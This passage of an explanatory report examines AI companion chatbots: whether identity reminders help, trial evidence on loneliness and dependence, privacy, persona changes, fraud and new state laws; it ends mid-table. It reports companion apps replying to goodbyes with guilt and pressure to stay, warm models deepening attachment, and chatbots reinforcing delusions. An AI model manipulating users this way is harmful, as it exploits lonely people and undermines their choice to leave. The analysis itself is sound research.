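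Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also discuss what happens when something breaks the illusion. In WUWM's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real* (2026), a radio interview, Laestadius says that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved in ways far outside what they expected. The Harvard Gazette (2025) mentions grief after app updates that alter a companion's persona, and *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found posts by Character.AI users who grieved when a chatbot was deleted or became inaccessible. But these users had lost the companion they knew, whereas a reminder interrupts it for one line. A reminder is most like that loss when the companion has to deliver it and drops its usual manner to do so, so a notice in the margin of the app would probably be gentler.

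The claim about suicide is the most serious and has the least evidence. The pair refer to a final message in which a young person who died wished to join the chatbot in its reality. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who had written phrases used in an online community about moving to other realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to the chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both. These cases give no reason to think that a reminder contributed to any death, but they justify watching for this harm in any study of reminders because it would be irreversible.

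Both researchers object to chatbots repeating on a schedule that they are AI to people who have not asked, but neither wants chatbots to hide it. Laestadius told WUWM that a chatbot should never lie about its status and that marketing should never leave it ambiguous.

### Who might still need a reminder

An expert panel of the American Psychological Association, by contrast, encouraged developers to build in these notifications, WUWM reports. The objection that users already know they are talking to an AI is weak for at least four groups of users.

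Children show the limits of disclosure most clearly. A ten-year-old may be able to say that Dana is an AI and still not understand that she can't miss him when he is at school. California reserves timed reminders for minors, which makes more sense than sending them to everyone, though no one appears to have tested whether the reminders help.

People with dementia or other cognitive impairments may not remember the first notice. A repeated reminder might have gotten through to Thongbue Wongbandue, the man who set out to meet Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults* describes growing interest in AI companions for people with memory loss, so this group may grow. However, people who forget earlier reminders could be disappointed again each time they learn that their companion is an AI.

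A reminder directly contradicts the false belief that delusional users hold. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that when a user shows signs of psychosis or despair, a chatbot should stop mirroring delusions and direct the user to human help. It also calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single notice. But a delusional person may not believe the reminders. Someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in the software may read "I am an AI and have no feelings" as something the company forced it to write.

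Finally, awareness may fade during long role-play, as *RealityTest* suggested on thin evidence. The user need not come to believe he is talking to a human. Laestadius herself observes that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. "You are talking to an AI" gives such a user no new information, but New York's message must also state that the companion cannot feel human emotion, which contradicts something he may half believe. Frei and Sparzynski describe a North Carolina bill that would go further by requiring companions to disclose that they are statistical models and do not experience love or lust. Such a message is more likely to change an attached user's mind than one about identity, though it may also be more likely to hurt him.

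The sharpest disagreement is about timing. The Undark piece recommends reminders during emotional conversations, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting them to such conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to do harm in these conversations, at least if the user is talking about loneliness, and want to find out when to pause them. A three-hour timer suits neither view, because it goes off regardless of what the user is saying.

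Part of the disagreement disappears if confusion, rather than emotion, triggers disclosure. A user who writes "I've booked my train, which exit will you be at?" needs to be told that nobody will be there. But if a user writes "I know you're not real but you're all I've got", repeating that fact would be pointless and rather cruel. Software will not always distinguish these cases, since the first message might be part of a story, but interrupting a story by mistake does little harm.

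### The same sentence for the ninetieth time

People respond less over time to something that keeps recurring without consequence, such as a ticking clock. This is called habituation, and it affects warnings too. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements as people saw computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, users became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions apps requested. Warnings whose appearance kept changing lost much less of their effect.

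Someone in New York who talks to an AI companion for seven hours a day sees a notice that it is an AI at the start, after three hours and after six. That adds up to 90 notices in a month if each day counts as one interaction, and by the second week he will probably dismiss them without reading. Someone who chats for 40 minutes each evening sees only the opening notice, and the day between notices may restore some of his attention, though probably not all.

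Identity reminders may well lose their effect faster than security warnings. People have some reason to keep reading security warnings, which require a decision and occasionally flag a real danger, but an identity reminder never changes and requires no response. Its effect would also be strongest in the first few days, when there is little attachment to prevent, and weakest months later, when attachment is at its height. Lawmakers want close to the opposite. Changing the wording and appearance should slow the decline, but users would still be reading something they already know.

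Habituation also weakens part of the case against reminders, because a message can't make users feel lonely once they stop reading it. If reminders do cause distress, most users should feel it early and then less over time. Lonely users may be an exception, since people habituate more slowly to strong stimuli than to weak ones. A contented user might stop noticing the reminder within a week while a lonely one continued to feel it. In that case, a fixed schedule would gradually lose its benefits while still causing harm. This is speculation from a general principle, but it is a good reason to study isolated users separately rather than rely on an average.

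### The trial that nobody has run

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned identity reminders over several weeks. Several long experiments are similar in other respects, and some of them appear in a search for "reminders" even though they didn't test identity reminders in this way.

| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 21 days | Replika or word games |
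| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and the topic |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | about 3,500 | 4 weeks | How strongly the AI sought a relationship |

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) both sent participants reminders, but these were about their daily task, not the AI's identity. The second study's 28-day design matches that of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) shows that changing the AI's behaviour can alter attachment over a month. But Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of switching between text and voice or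 changing the topic, which suggests that a one-line disclosure would have a small effect, if any.

A trial of reminders should recruit adults who have already used a companion app for at least a month, because volunteers who start on the first day of the study have no established relationship to test. It would need five groups:

- a single notice at the start of the study and nothing afterwards
- the same sentence every day and every three hours, as in New York
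- the same schedule with changing words and appearance
- reminders only during emotional conversations
- neutral interruptions on New York's schedule, such as a tip about the app's settings

The group that receives neutral interruptions matters because any message that breaks into a conversation may annoy people or prompt them to log off. Without that group, researchers could mistake the effect of the interruption for the effect of the disclosure. A further trial could compare the messages "this is an AI" and "this AI cannot feel anything for you".

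Twelve weeks would be long enough for participants to get used to the reminders. Each week, they would report their attachment, loneliness, mood and contact with other people, and say whether they thought the companion had feelings. The app would record how much they wrote, and with their consent, researchers could count how often they confided something personal. A one-question mood rating shortly after some reminders would pick up brief distress that a weekly survey would miss, and a memory test would show whether people still read the message. A last survey four weeks after the reminders stopped would show whether any change persisted.

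A reminder to people who already know should do less than the label in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, which reduced closeness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the trial should be able to detect a difference of 0.2. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 0.05 level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people, or 1,960 in all, and more if the researchers adjust for making several comparisons. Many will drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them again about a year later, 108 of whom had given up chatbots. Losses over twelve weeks should be smaller. If 60% stayed, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,270 people. They should also keep surveying those who delete the app, since leaving might be the main effect of a reminder, for better or worse.

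Even a trial of this size could miss a rare event such as a suicidal crisis. If none of the 392 people in a group had one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8% (roughly 3 / 392), or nearly 8,000 people on an app with a million users. The researchers would have to exclude anyone already in crisis, arrange for a clinician to follow up alarming answers, and agree in advance when to stop the trial. Laestadius told WUWM that ethical approval for studying people in emotional crisis is hard to get, and that the chatbot companies hold the data that could answer the question. She would like them to share it and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.

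An operator can't lawfully withhold the reminders from a control group in New York, but differences between state laws could allow another kind of study. Washington and Connecticut start requiring notices in January 2027, and many other states will not. If a company introduces the notices only where it must, researchers could compare how its users in Washington and in a state without such a law change over the following months. The comparison would be weaker than a randomised trial, because the new laws introduce other safeguards at the same time, but it could cover far more people. It would need records from before January, which the companies already have.

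## What harm can come to people who know it is an AI and do not mind?

The man who picked Dana from a menu of characters already knows she is an AI, so he has no false belief for a notice to correct. Her company might still harm him or do him good. The evidence comes mostly from surveys and from experiments lasting a few weeks. With surveys, it is hard to separate the effects of a companion from the reasons people wanted one.

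### How many people, and why they don't mind

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion, and about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most AI companion users must therefore have had such a friendship, because even if everyone without one had used an AI companion, they would make up only about 7 of every 33 users. In most countries, users were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or low one, although almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

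Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed young people in 11 countries and found a similar share. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

Survey figures for adults depend heavily on the question asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Far more had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT than a companionship product. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users had significant social or emotional interactions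 with AI. A third of that group, or about 9% of US adults online, considered the AI a friend. Someone who asked ChatGPT for comfort once after a bad day could count towards the UK figure, so these surveys don't show that a third of adults have anything like a relationship with Dana.

People give fairly ordinary reasons for not minding. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that these systems are available at any hour for little or no money, and that users needn't worry about annoying them or being judged. In the online discussions analysed in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), many people had turned to AI when they were lonely or when the support they had seemed insufficient. They found its replies attentive or empathetic, though they knew it was artificial. Others disagreed, and one told people to go out and meet someone real.

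Some users go further and consider the bond real whatever is on the other side. If the man feels calmer after telling Dana about his day, his calm is real even though Dana is an AI. Her being an AI would, however, contradict a belief that she was glad to hear from him. Many users also want something less demanding than a romance. When 331 continuing Character.AI users described their chatbots for *Living with AI Companions*, 42.3% of the descriptions fitted a supportive companion and only 3.6% a romantic or intimate partner. Because these were all continuing users, the sample may leave out people who did mind and stopped using the chatbots.

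### What the trials found

In four randomised trials, people used a chatbot regularly for two to four weeks. Three of these appeared earlier as models for a trial of reminders. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia (UBC), describes the fourth, which took place there.

| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers assigned | Effect on loneliness or social health |
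|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | A chatbot, a human peer or a journal | Only the human peer reduced loneliness |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and the topic | No clear effect |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | 2,028 | 4 weeks | How strongly the AI sought a relationship, and the topic | No significant effect of relationship-seeking |

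The UBC trial gives the most direct comparison between a machine and a person. First-semester students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to support someone else. The trial didn't test that explanation separately.

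In the Replika trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked for at least ten minutes a day and analysed the 155 people who finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships with family and friends. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, though, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about

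2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45

standard deviations or larger. It makes a large effect on the average user unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one in either direction. Halfway through, people in the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game group. That difference had gone by the last day.

Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, ran a randomised trial in which they asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month. People who chose to chat for longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. News coverage can easily misread this result, the most striking in the trial, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people chatted. A man whose closest friend has just moved away, for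 example, may feel lonelier and chat more for the same reason.

Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but this isn't evidence that the chatbot helped, because every group used one. The first version of the paper also reported that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. That analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which depended partly on whether people were assigned voice or text, so it was no longer a clean comparison of randomised groups. The later analysis found no such effect.

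Some research is more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that feeling heard helped explain the relief. This may be compatible with the UBC result if a conversation helps for the evening but does little to change how lonely someone feels in general. UBC's students also had many chances to meet people, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks companions could be more valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

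Nearly everyone in these trials was a paid volunteer or a student who started a new routine of a few minutes a day. Only surveys cover people like someone who has spent two hours a night with Dana for a year. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The better measure therefore suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but offers little evidence that chatbots then make it worse.

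### Emotional dependence

There is good evidence that an AI's manner can make people more attached to it, even when they know it is an AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions showed emotion, claimed to have experiences and expressed personal interest in the user. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

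The warm versions made people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the cold versions did, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by almost as much. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. The researchers describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addictions. After a month, the warm versions had brought no measurable benefit or harm to mood or social health.

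The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and classed 23% as showing signs of this pattern. Chance alone would put about a quarter of people in each group, so the 23% doesn't measure how many became dependent. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern, or about four in a hundred. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11.

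People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway between neutral and that moderately warm version.

The evidence for dependence that damages someone's life is much weaker. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 14 of the 65 people from the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had continued using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 who had continued with the word games. Most people who try a companion because a researcher asked them to evidently find it easy to stop using, though those who seek one out may find it harder.

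### Less time with other people

Over a year, *Living with AI Companions* found that people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and that those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links are weak. A user one standard deviation above average in the intensity of chatbot use was about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people. An equal difference in time with people went with a difference of about 0.14 in well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of

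0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

standard deviations by this route, which nobody would notice. The survey also measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so it can't show which came first. An average may hide people for whom the effect is much larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions, but again this is a correlation.

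The best evidence that AI displaces time with other people comes from users who mostly weren't looking for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. A random member of the two-week group would have been less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time.

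Two weeks after the trial, the gap was somewhat larger, at 0.16, but this figure is less certain because 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group had stopped answering by then. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have reported the improvement they expected.

Only 3.2% of the conversations collected for that study concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some of those who gave it up said they had gone back to asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help. AI can apparently reduce human contact without anyone becoming attached to it, because it removes a reason to ring someone. A notice saying "this is an AI" does not affect this. Dana might displace more contact than a work assistant does, because she offers company, but the experiment didn't test that.

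### Keeping people from leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, tested what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers held short conversations with chatbots on six apps, sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and collected 1,200 replies. Two people sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user with questions, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

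These replies are direct evidence of what the products do, so they are stronger evidence than users' recollections. The test doesn't show whether anyone designed the replies to keep people in the app. A model that has learned from fiction and flirtation may produce "You're leaving already?" without anyone intending it, although an operator that sees the line working has little reason to remove it. The chatbots had also given only four replies before the goodbye, so the test shows how they respond to someone they have barely talked to. Someone who has talked to Dana for six months might feel more guilt at the same words, or might have learned to ignore them.

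A user who knows that Dana is an AI knows it won't sit alone in the dark when he logs off. A sad message asking him to stay can still work, because people respond to such messages before they reason about who sent them. A few extra minutes in an app is a small harm, but it becomes more serious if it happens every night to someone who needs to sleep, or if the operator charges by the message.

### Confidences and who keeps them

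People tell these systems a great deal. In the trial of warm and cold models, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their ratings for every other sign of attachment. Their comfort was high even with the cold models. Talking about emotional subjects raised it further, and this effect more than doubled over the month.

In many countries the law gives some protection to what a patient tells a doctor or a client tells a lawyer, but that protection depends on a professional relationship, which a companion app normally doesn't have with its users. A court may be able to order the operator to hand over the conversations, a thief may steal them, and a new owner may buy them along with the company. Strong evidence shows that people confide in these apps, but how often this leads to harm is unknown. An accurate AI label may even give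 users a misleading sense of privacy, since they can easily infer from it that no human is reading the conversation, which may be false.

### When the companion changes

In 2023 the company behind Replika disabled the chatbot's erotic role-play because of concerns that children might see it. *AI Gossip* (2025), a philosophy paper, describes anger, grief and confusion in Replika's online communities, and says users felt betrayed by both the chatbot and the company. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that roughly half of Replika's users had designated it a romantic partner. Some called their companions "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

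They all knew that Replika was an AI, since the company advertised it as one. They lost a way of talking that they had come to rely on, while something with the same name and face still answered. This loss differs from a death and from the discovery of a fraud. OpenAI faced a milder reaction of this kind in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Some users complained that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored the older model for paying subscribers.

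Users can suffer a loss even when the operator does not intend any change. In one Reddit post collected in *Technically Love* (2026), a user opened the app and found that "Sarah was not there". Another user had lost the password to their Replika of two years and wrote about feeling guilty, as if they had left the chatbot waiting.

This kind of grief is well documented, but how often it occurs and how long it lasts are not, because people who were not upset by the change had no reason to post about it. The trial of warm and cold models weakly suggests that even a brief relationship can cause it. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and 44% chose to say goodbye to the model even though it took extra time.

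### Delusion and self-harm

The most serious claims come from lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in Florida, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A suit filed in December 2025 alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. A complaint presents only one side's account, and even complete chat logs may not show what would have happened without the chatbot, because someone may write to it all night as a result of despair they already felt.

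Trials cannot settle this question because they are too small and researchers exclude or protect the people most at risk. After a month of talking to a warm model, people were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious or have feelings than people who had talked to a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI. Most still didn't believe it was conscious or had feelings, and a 5-point shift is far from a delusion. For someone already losing touch with reality, a warm and agreeable correspondent could plausibly make matters worse. The harm could be grave, though the evidence for it is weak.

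### Could it harm anyone else?

A fraudster normally has to hide that Dana is an AI, but may not need to if the user doesn't mind. She could admit to being a program and still recommend a fraudulent investment, or falsely claim that the company will delete her unless he pays for her server. Several findings make this plausible. Users who know they are talking to an AI still become attached to it, two romance-fraud victims wanted to pay for a relationship they knew was false, and a chatbot arguing for a policy was just as persuasive with a prominent AI label as without one. None of these findings comes from a fraud of this kind, so the idea is conjecture. If it is right, a label would protect him very little, because he would already know that Dana is an AI and the lie would be about the investment or the server.

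People who don't mind could also weaken the general expectation that a correspondent is human, though this is conjecture. If a third of young people are used to AI companions, fewer of them may ask a new match whether she is real, and dating sites may feel less pressure to remove fake profiles. The opposite could also happen. When customers don't mind an AI, an honest operator loses little by labelling it, so the operators who still hide it would increasingly be those with something to gain from deception. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people are indifferent only on apps where they chose an AI. A man can be content with an AI companion and still be furious to learn that a woman he met on a dating site was a program.

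### What an informed adult can agree to

Adults are generally free to spend their evenings on things other people consider a waste of time. The man with the menu knows what Dana is, enjoys her company and harms nobody by talking to her. Human friends may not be available to him, and his realistic alternative may be television. The trials partly support this argument, since a few minutes a day did the average participant no measurable harm, and Sam improved students' moods. If an adult understands all this and carries on, others should respect the choice, even if the research never shows a lasting benefit.

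But the label "Dana is an AI" doesn't give him enough information to consent to everything that follows. He also needs to know that her warmth may make him want her more while he enjoys her less, that the operator keeps the conversations, and that next month's update may change her. *Alignment Is Not Enough* argues that Replika should have been required to tell users it was designed to produce emotional attachment, and to get their consent before altering a companion's persona. If he knew these things, he could reasonably accept the risk of attachment or later loss, as people do when they take in an elderly dog.

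Dependence is harder, because he agrees at the start and the product may change what he wants afterwards. Friendships and hobbies do this too, so a changed preference isn't proof that something has gone wrong. A better test is whether he can still cut down when he decides to. This is why manipulation at parting matters more than the few minutes it costs. Consent to a continuing relationship depends on being able to end it, and a message designed to make him feel guilty for leaving interferes with that decision. He can't be said to have accepted this merely because he knew that a machine would send the message. (Laws on manipulative design are a matter for the next section.)

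Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals has probably never considered that it might displace a phone call to a parent, so they can't weigh that harm when deciding whether to use it. Telling them would help, but the average effect Zhao and colleagues found is so small that many would sensibly continue.

Consent doesn't answer the concern about a ten-year-old or someone who believes a conscious being is trapped in the software, because neither is in a position to give it. The man also can't consent for other people. If he tells Dana about his sister's illness, the operator holds his sister's medical history as well as his own secrets, even though she has never used the app.

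## What can protect people where a notice does not?

A legal duty to give notice does little for the man who believes a fraudster's Dana is a nurse, or for the man who picked her from a menu. The first man needs a way to learn the truth, or at least to keep his savings, without relying on the operator's honesty. The second man's protection depends on how the operator lets Dana behave. Recent US laws regulate that behavior, but mostly for children.

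### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Some dating apps have new users record a short video selfie, which software checks for signs of a live person and then compares with the profile pictures. Tinder began requiring this of new users in California in 2025. The check makes it harder to use stolen photographs, so it protects unaware users from human impostors as well as from AI. However, it shows only that someone with the right face held the phone during the check.

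A personhood credential, which researchers proposed in 2024, would reveal less about its holder. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then stores a cryptographic credential on their phone. When a dating site requires proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The site also receives a code unique to that person on that site, which would let it detect a second account and stop a fraudster from opening a thousand alone.

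Neither check establishes who writes the messages. A woman in Leeds can pass both and let an AI answer her matches, and so can a worker in a fraud compound. If each of the 300 people in the Myanmar division had one verified account, and an AI handled 100 conversations per account, the division could write to 30,000 targets at once. A site would also have to limit how many people one account can write to, and few honest daters would notice the limit.

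The check fails if the fraudster controls the app, as on the fake dating apps Anthropic found, because he can give every persona a badge. It also loses much of its value once a couple moves to an ordinary messaging app. No published trial seems to have measured whether verification reduces losses, and a badge might make a verified fraudster more convincing.

### Tests a user can set

A man with doubts can test Dana himself. Asking her outright works only if the developer has trained the model to answer honestly and the operator hasn't overridden that training. He can also ask for something that is easy for a person and hard for a program, such as a photograph with three fingers raised or a video call. These tests go out of date because operators can read the same advice as daters and learn what to fix. Image generators can now produce the photograph, and fraud compounds hire people to appear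 on video calls, sometimes with face-swapping software.

An outdated test can do harm, because passing it still reassures people. Suppose a man puts the chance that Dana is fake at 5%, and nine in ten genuine women would agree to a video call. If only one fake in 20 could manage the call, seeing her on screen should lower his estimate to

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. If six fakes in ten could manage it, the same call should lower his estimate only to about 3.4%. He would probably feel equally reassured in both cases.

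Checks outside the conversation should remain useful for longer as language models improve. A user can search for the contact's photograph, ask the hospital whether it has the ward the contact named, or suggest coffee in a public place. A better language model doesn't help the operator pass these checks, which can also expose a human fraudster. The evidence is a handful of cases, such as Epstein's weather report and the bank customers who recognised their own story in other people's. The checks fail when the user accepts an excuse, and they don't help a user who has no doubts.

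### Following the whole conversation

Software that reads a whole conversation may catch scams that message-by-message filters miss, because it can use the order of events, such as affection within days, followed by a move to another app, reasons for not meeting, and then talk of money. It updates its estimate of the likelihood of a scam as messages arrive and warns the user when that estimate passes a threshold. The scam-detection chatbot for Line works this way, and in 2025 Google added a feature to its Messages app that looks for scam patterns in conversations.

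Fraud is rare, so it is hard to decide when software should flag a conversation. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a fraud, and that the software catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. In 100,000 conversations it would flag 90 frauds and 999 honest conversations, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. That may be good enough for privately suggesting that someone be careful about money, but not for closing accounts. Waiting until someone mentions an investment would make the warnings more accurate, but by then the person targeted may have been attached for weeks.

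The software also has to scan every message, including private ones from people who are mostly honest and never agreed to this. Google reduced the loss of privacy by running its detection on the phone, so messages don't have to be sent to the company. At launch, the feature checked only conversations with people outside the user's contacts. That spares friends and relatives, but a man five weeks into a romance with Dana has probably saved the number, so the feature would not have checked their conversation.

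Such software checks for fraud rather than AI, so Dana may never trigger a warning if her operator wants only a man's company and a monthly subscription.

### Stopping the money

Safeguards at the point of payment work whether a person or a program wrote the messages. The bank's software flags an unusual payment, the customer sees a warning and answers questions, and staff can hold the money while they phone the customer. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours more if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay could have helped Fiona, who sent all her money within one weekend. It should help less with romance-baiting, where nothing is urgent and the victim thinks he is investing sensibly.

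Some victims mislead their bank or keep paying after the police have spoken to them. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict, for up to 30 days at a time, the account of someone who appears about to pay a fraudster and refuses to believe it is a scam. This overrides an adult's decision about their own money, so it is hard to justify except as a last resort, but for a few victims nothing gentler seems to work.

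Reimbursement helps victims after they have paid and gives banks a financial reason to prevent such payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to repay most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, so a romance-baiting victim who moves money to his own account at a crypto exchange and sends it on from there may get nothing back. Critics worry that people will be less careful if they expect a refund, but that probably matters little in romance fraud, because a man who thinks he is helping his girlfriend isn't considering the risk of a scam.

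Payment safeguards have better evidence behind them than the other measures available to users who don't know they are talking to an AI. Most people who received Western Australia's warning letters stopped sending money, although there was no control group. Payment safeguards could also protect users who know that Dana is an AI, if she asks them to pay for her server.

### Rules on how a companion may behave

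The man with the menu may face a companion that makes it hard for him to leave, rather than a fraud. New York has the broadest rules on this kind of conduct, though they protect only minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state Assembly had passed it unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

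The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. Eight concern companionship. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- imply that it has a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user
- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's feelings without being asked
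- use health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation

The other four concern more obvious dangers: promoting self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safeguards; and producing sexually explicit material. The law covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts customer service bots and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics.

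Under the 12-hour rule, a companion chatbot that a child writes to every evening couldn't bring up the child's quarrel with a friend from the night before. But the rule has no exception for safety, so it might also stop the chatbot from using the child's mention of suicide on Monday to understand a message on Tuesday.

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, avoids that problem. It turns off memory of past conversations by default but allows the use of information needed for a child's safety. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also turns off push notifications and limits children to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct, including simulating romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely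 on the chatbot for emotional support. The phrase "reasonable measures" leaves room for an occasional failure, which New York's wording doesn't clearly do.

SB 1119 may leave a gap when it starts. It repeals the three-hour reminders for known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement rules begin on July 1. Independent audits are due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

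### Connecticut's abandoned ban

DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the Connecticut bill would have barred operators from offering a companion to a minor if the companion was foreseeably "capable of" any listed harm, such as encouraging self-harm. No language model can pass that test with certainty, because a model that produced a forbidden reply once in ten million conversations would still be capable of it. DLA Piper therefore thought the law might amount to a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18. In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar test for the same reason.

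The signed Connecticut act doesn't contain the capability test that Tobey and colleagues describe as state law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) instead requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed conduct. Operators can comply with this requirement, but it lets the industry influence how strict the law is. If every company does little to stop its companions from sulking when users say goodbye, doing little might satisfy the law.

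The signed act also requires fewer notices than accounts of the earlier bill suggest. It requires hourly reminders only for minors and reminders every three hours for adults. It allows a permanent label instead, and requires no notice if a reasonable person wouldn't be misled.

The three laws treat the same conduct quite differently.

| Conduct with a minor | New York | California | Connecticut |
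|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to have feelings | Banned | Reasonable measures against both | Reasonable measures against claiming to be human, for users of any age |
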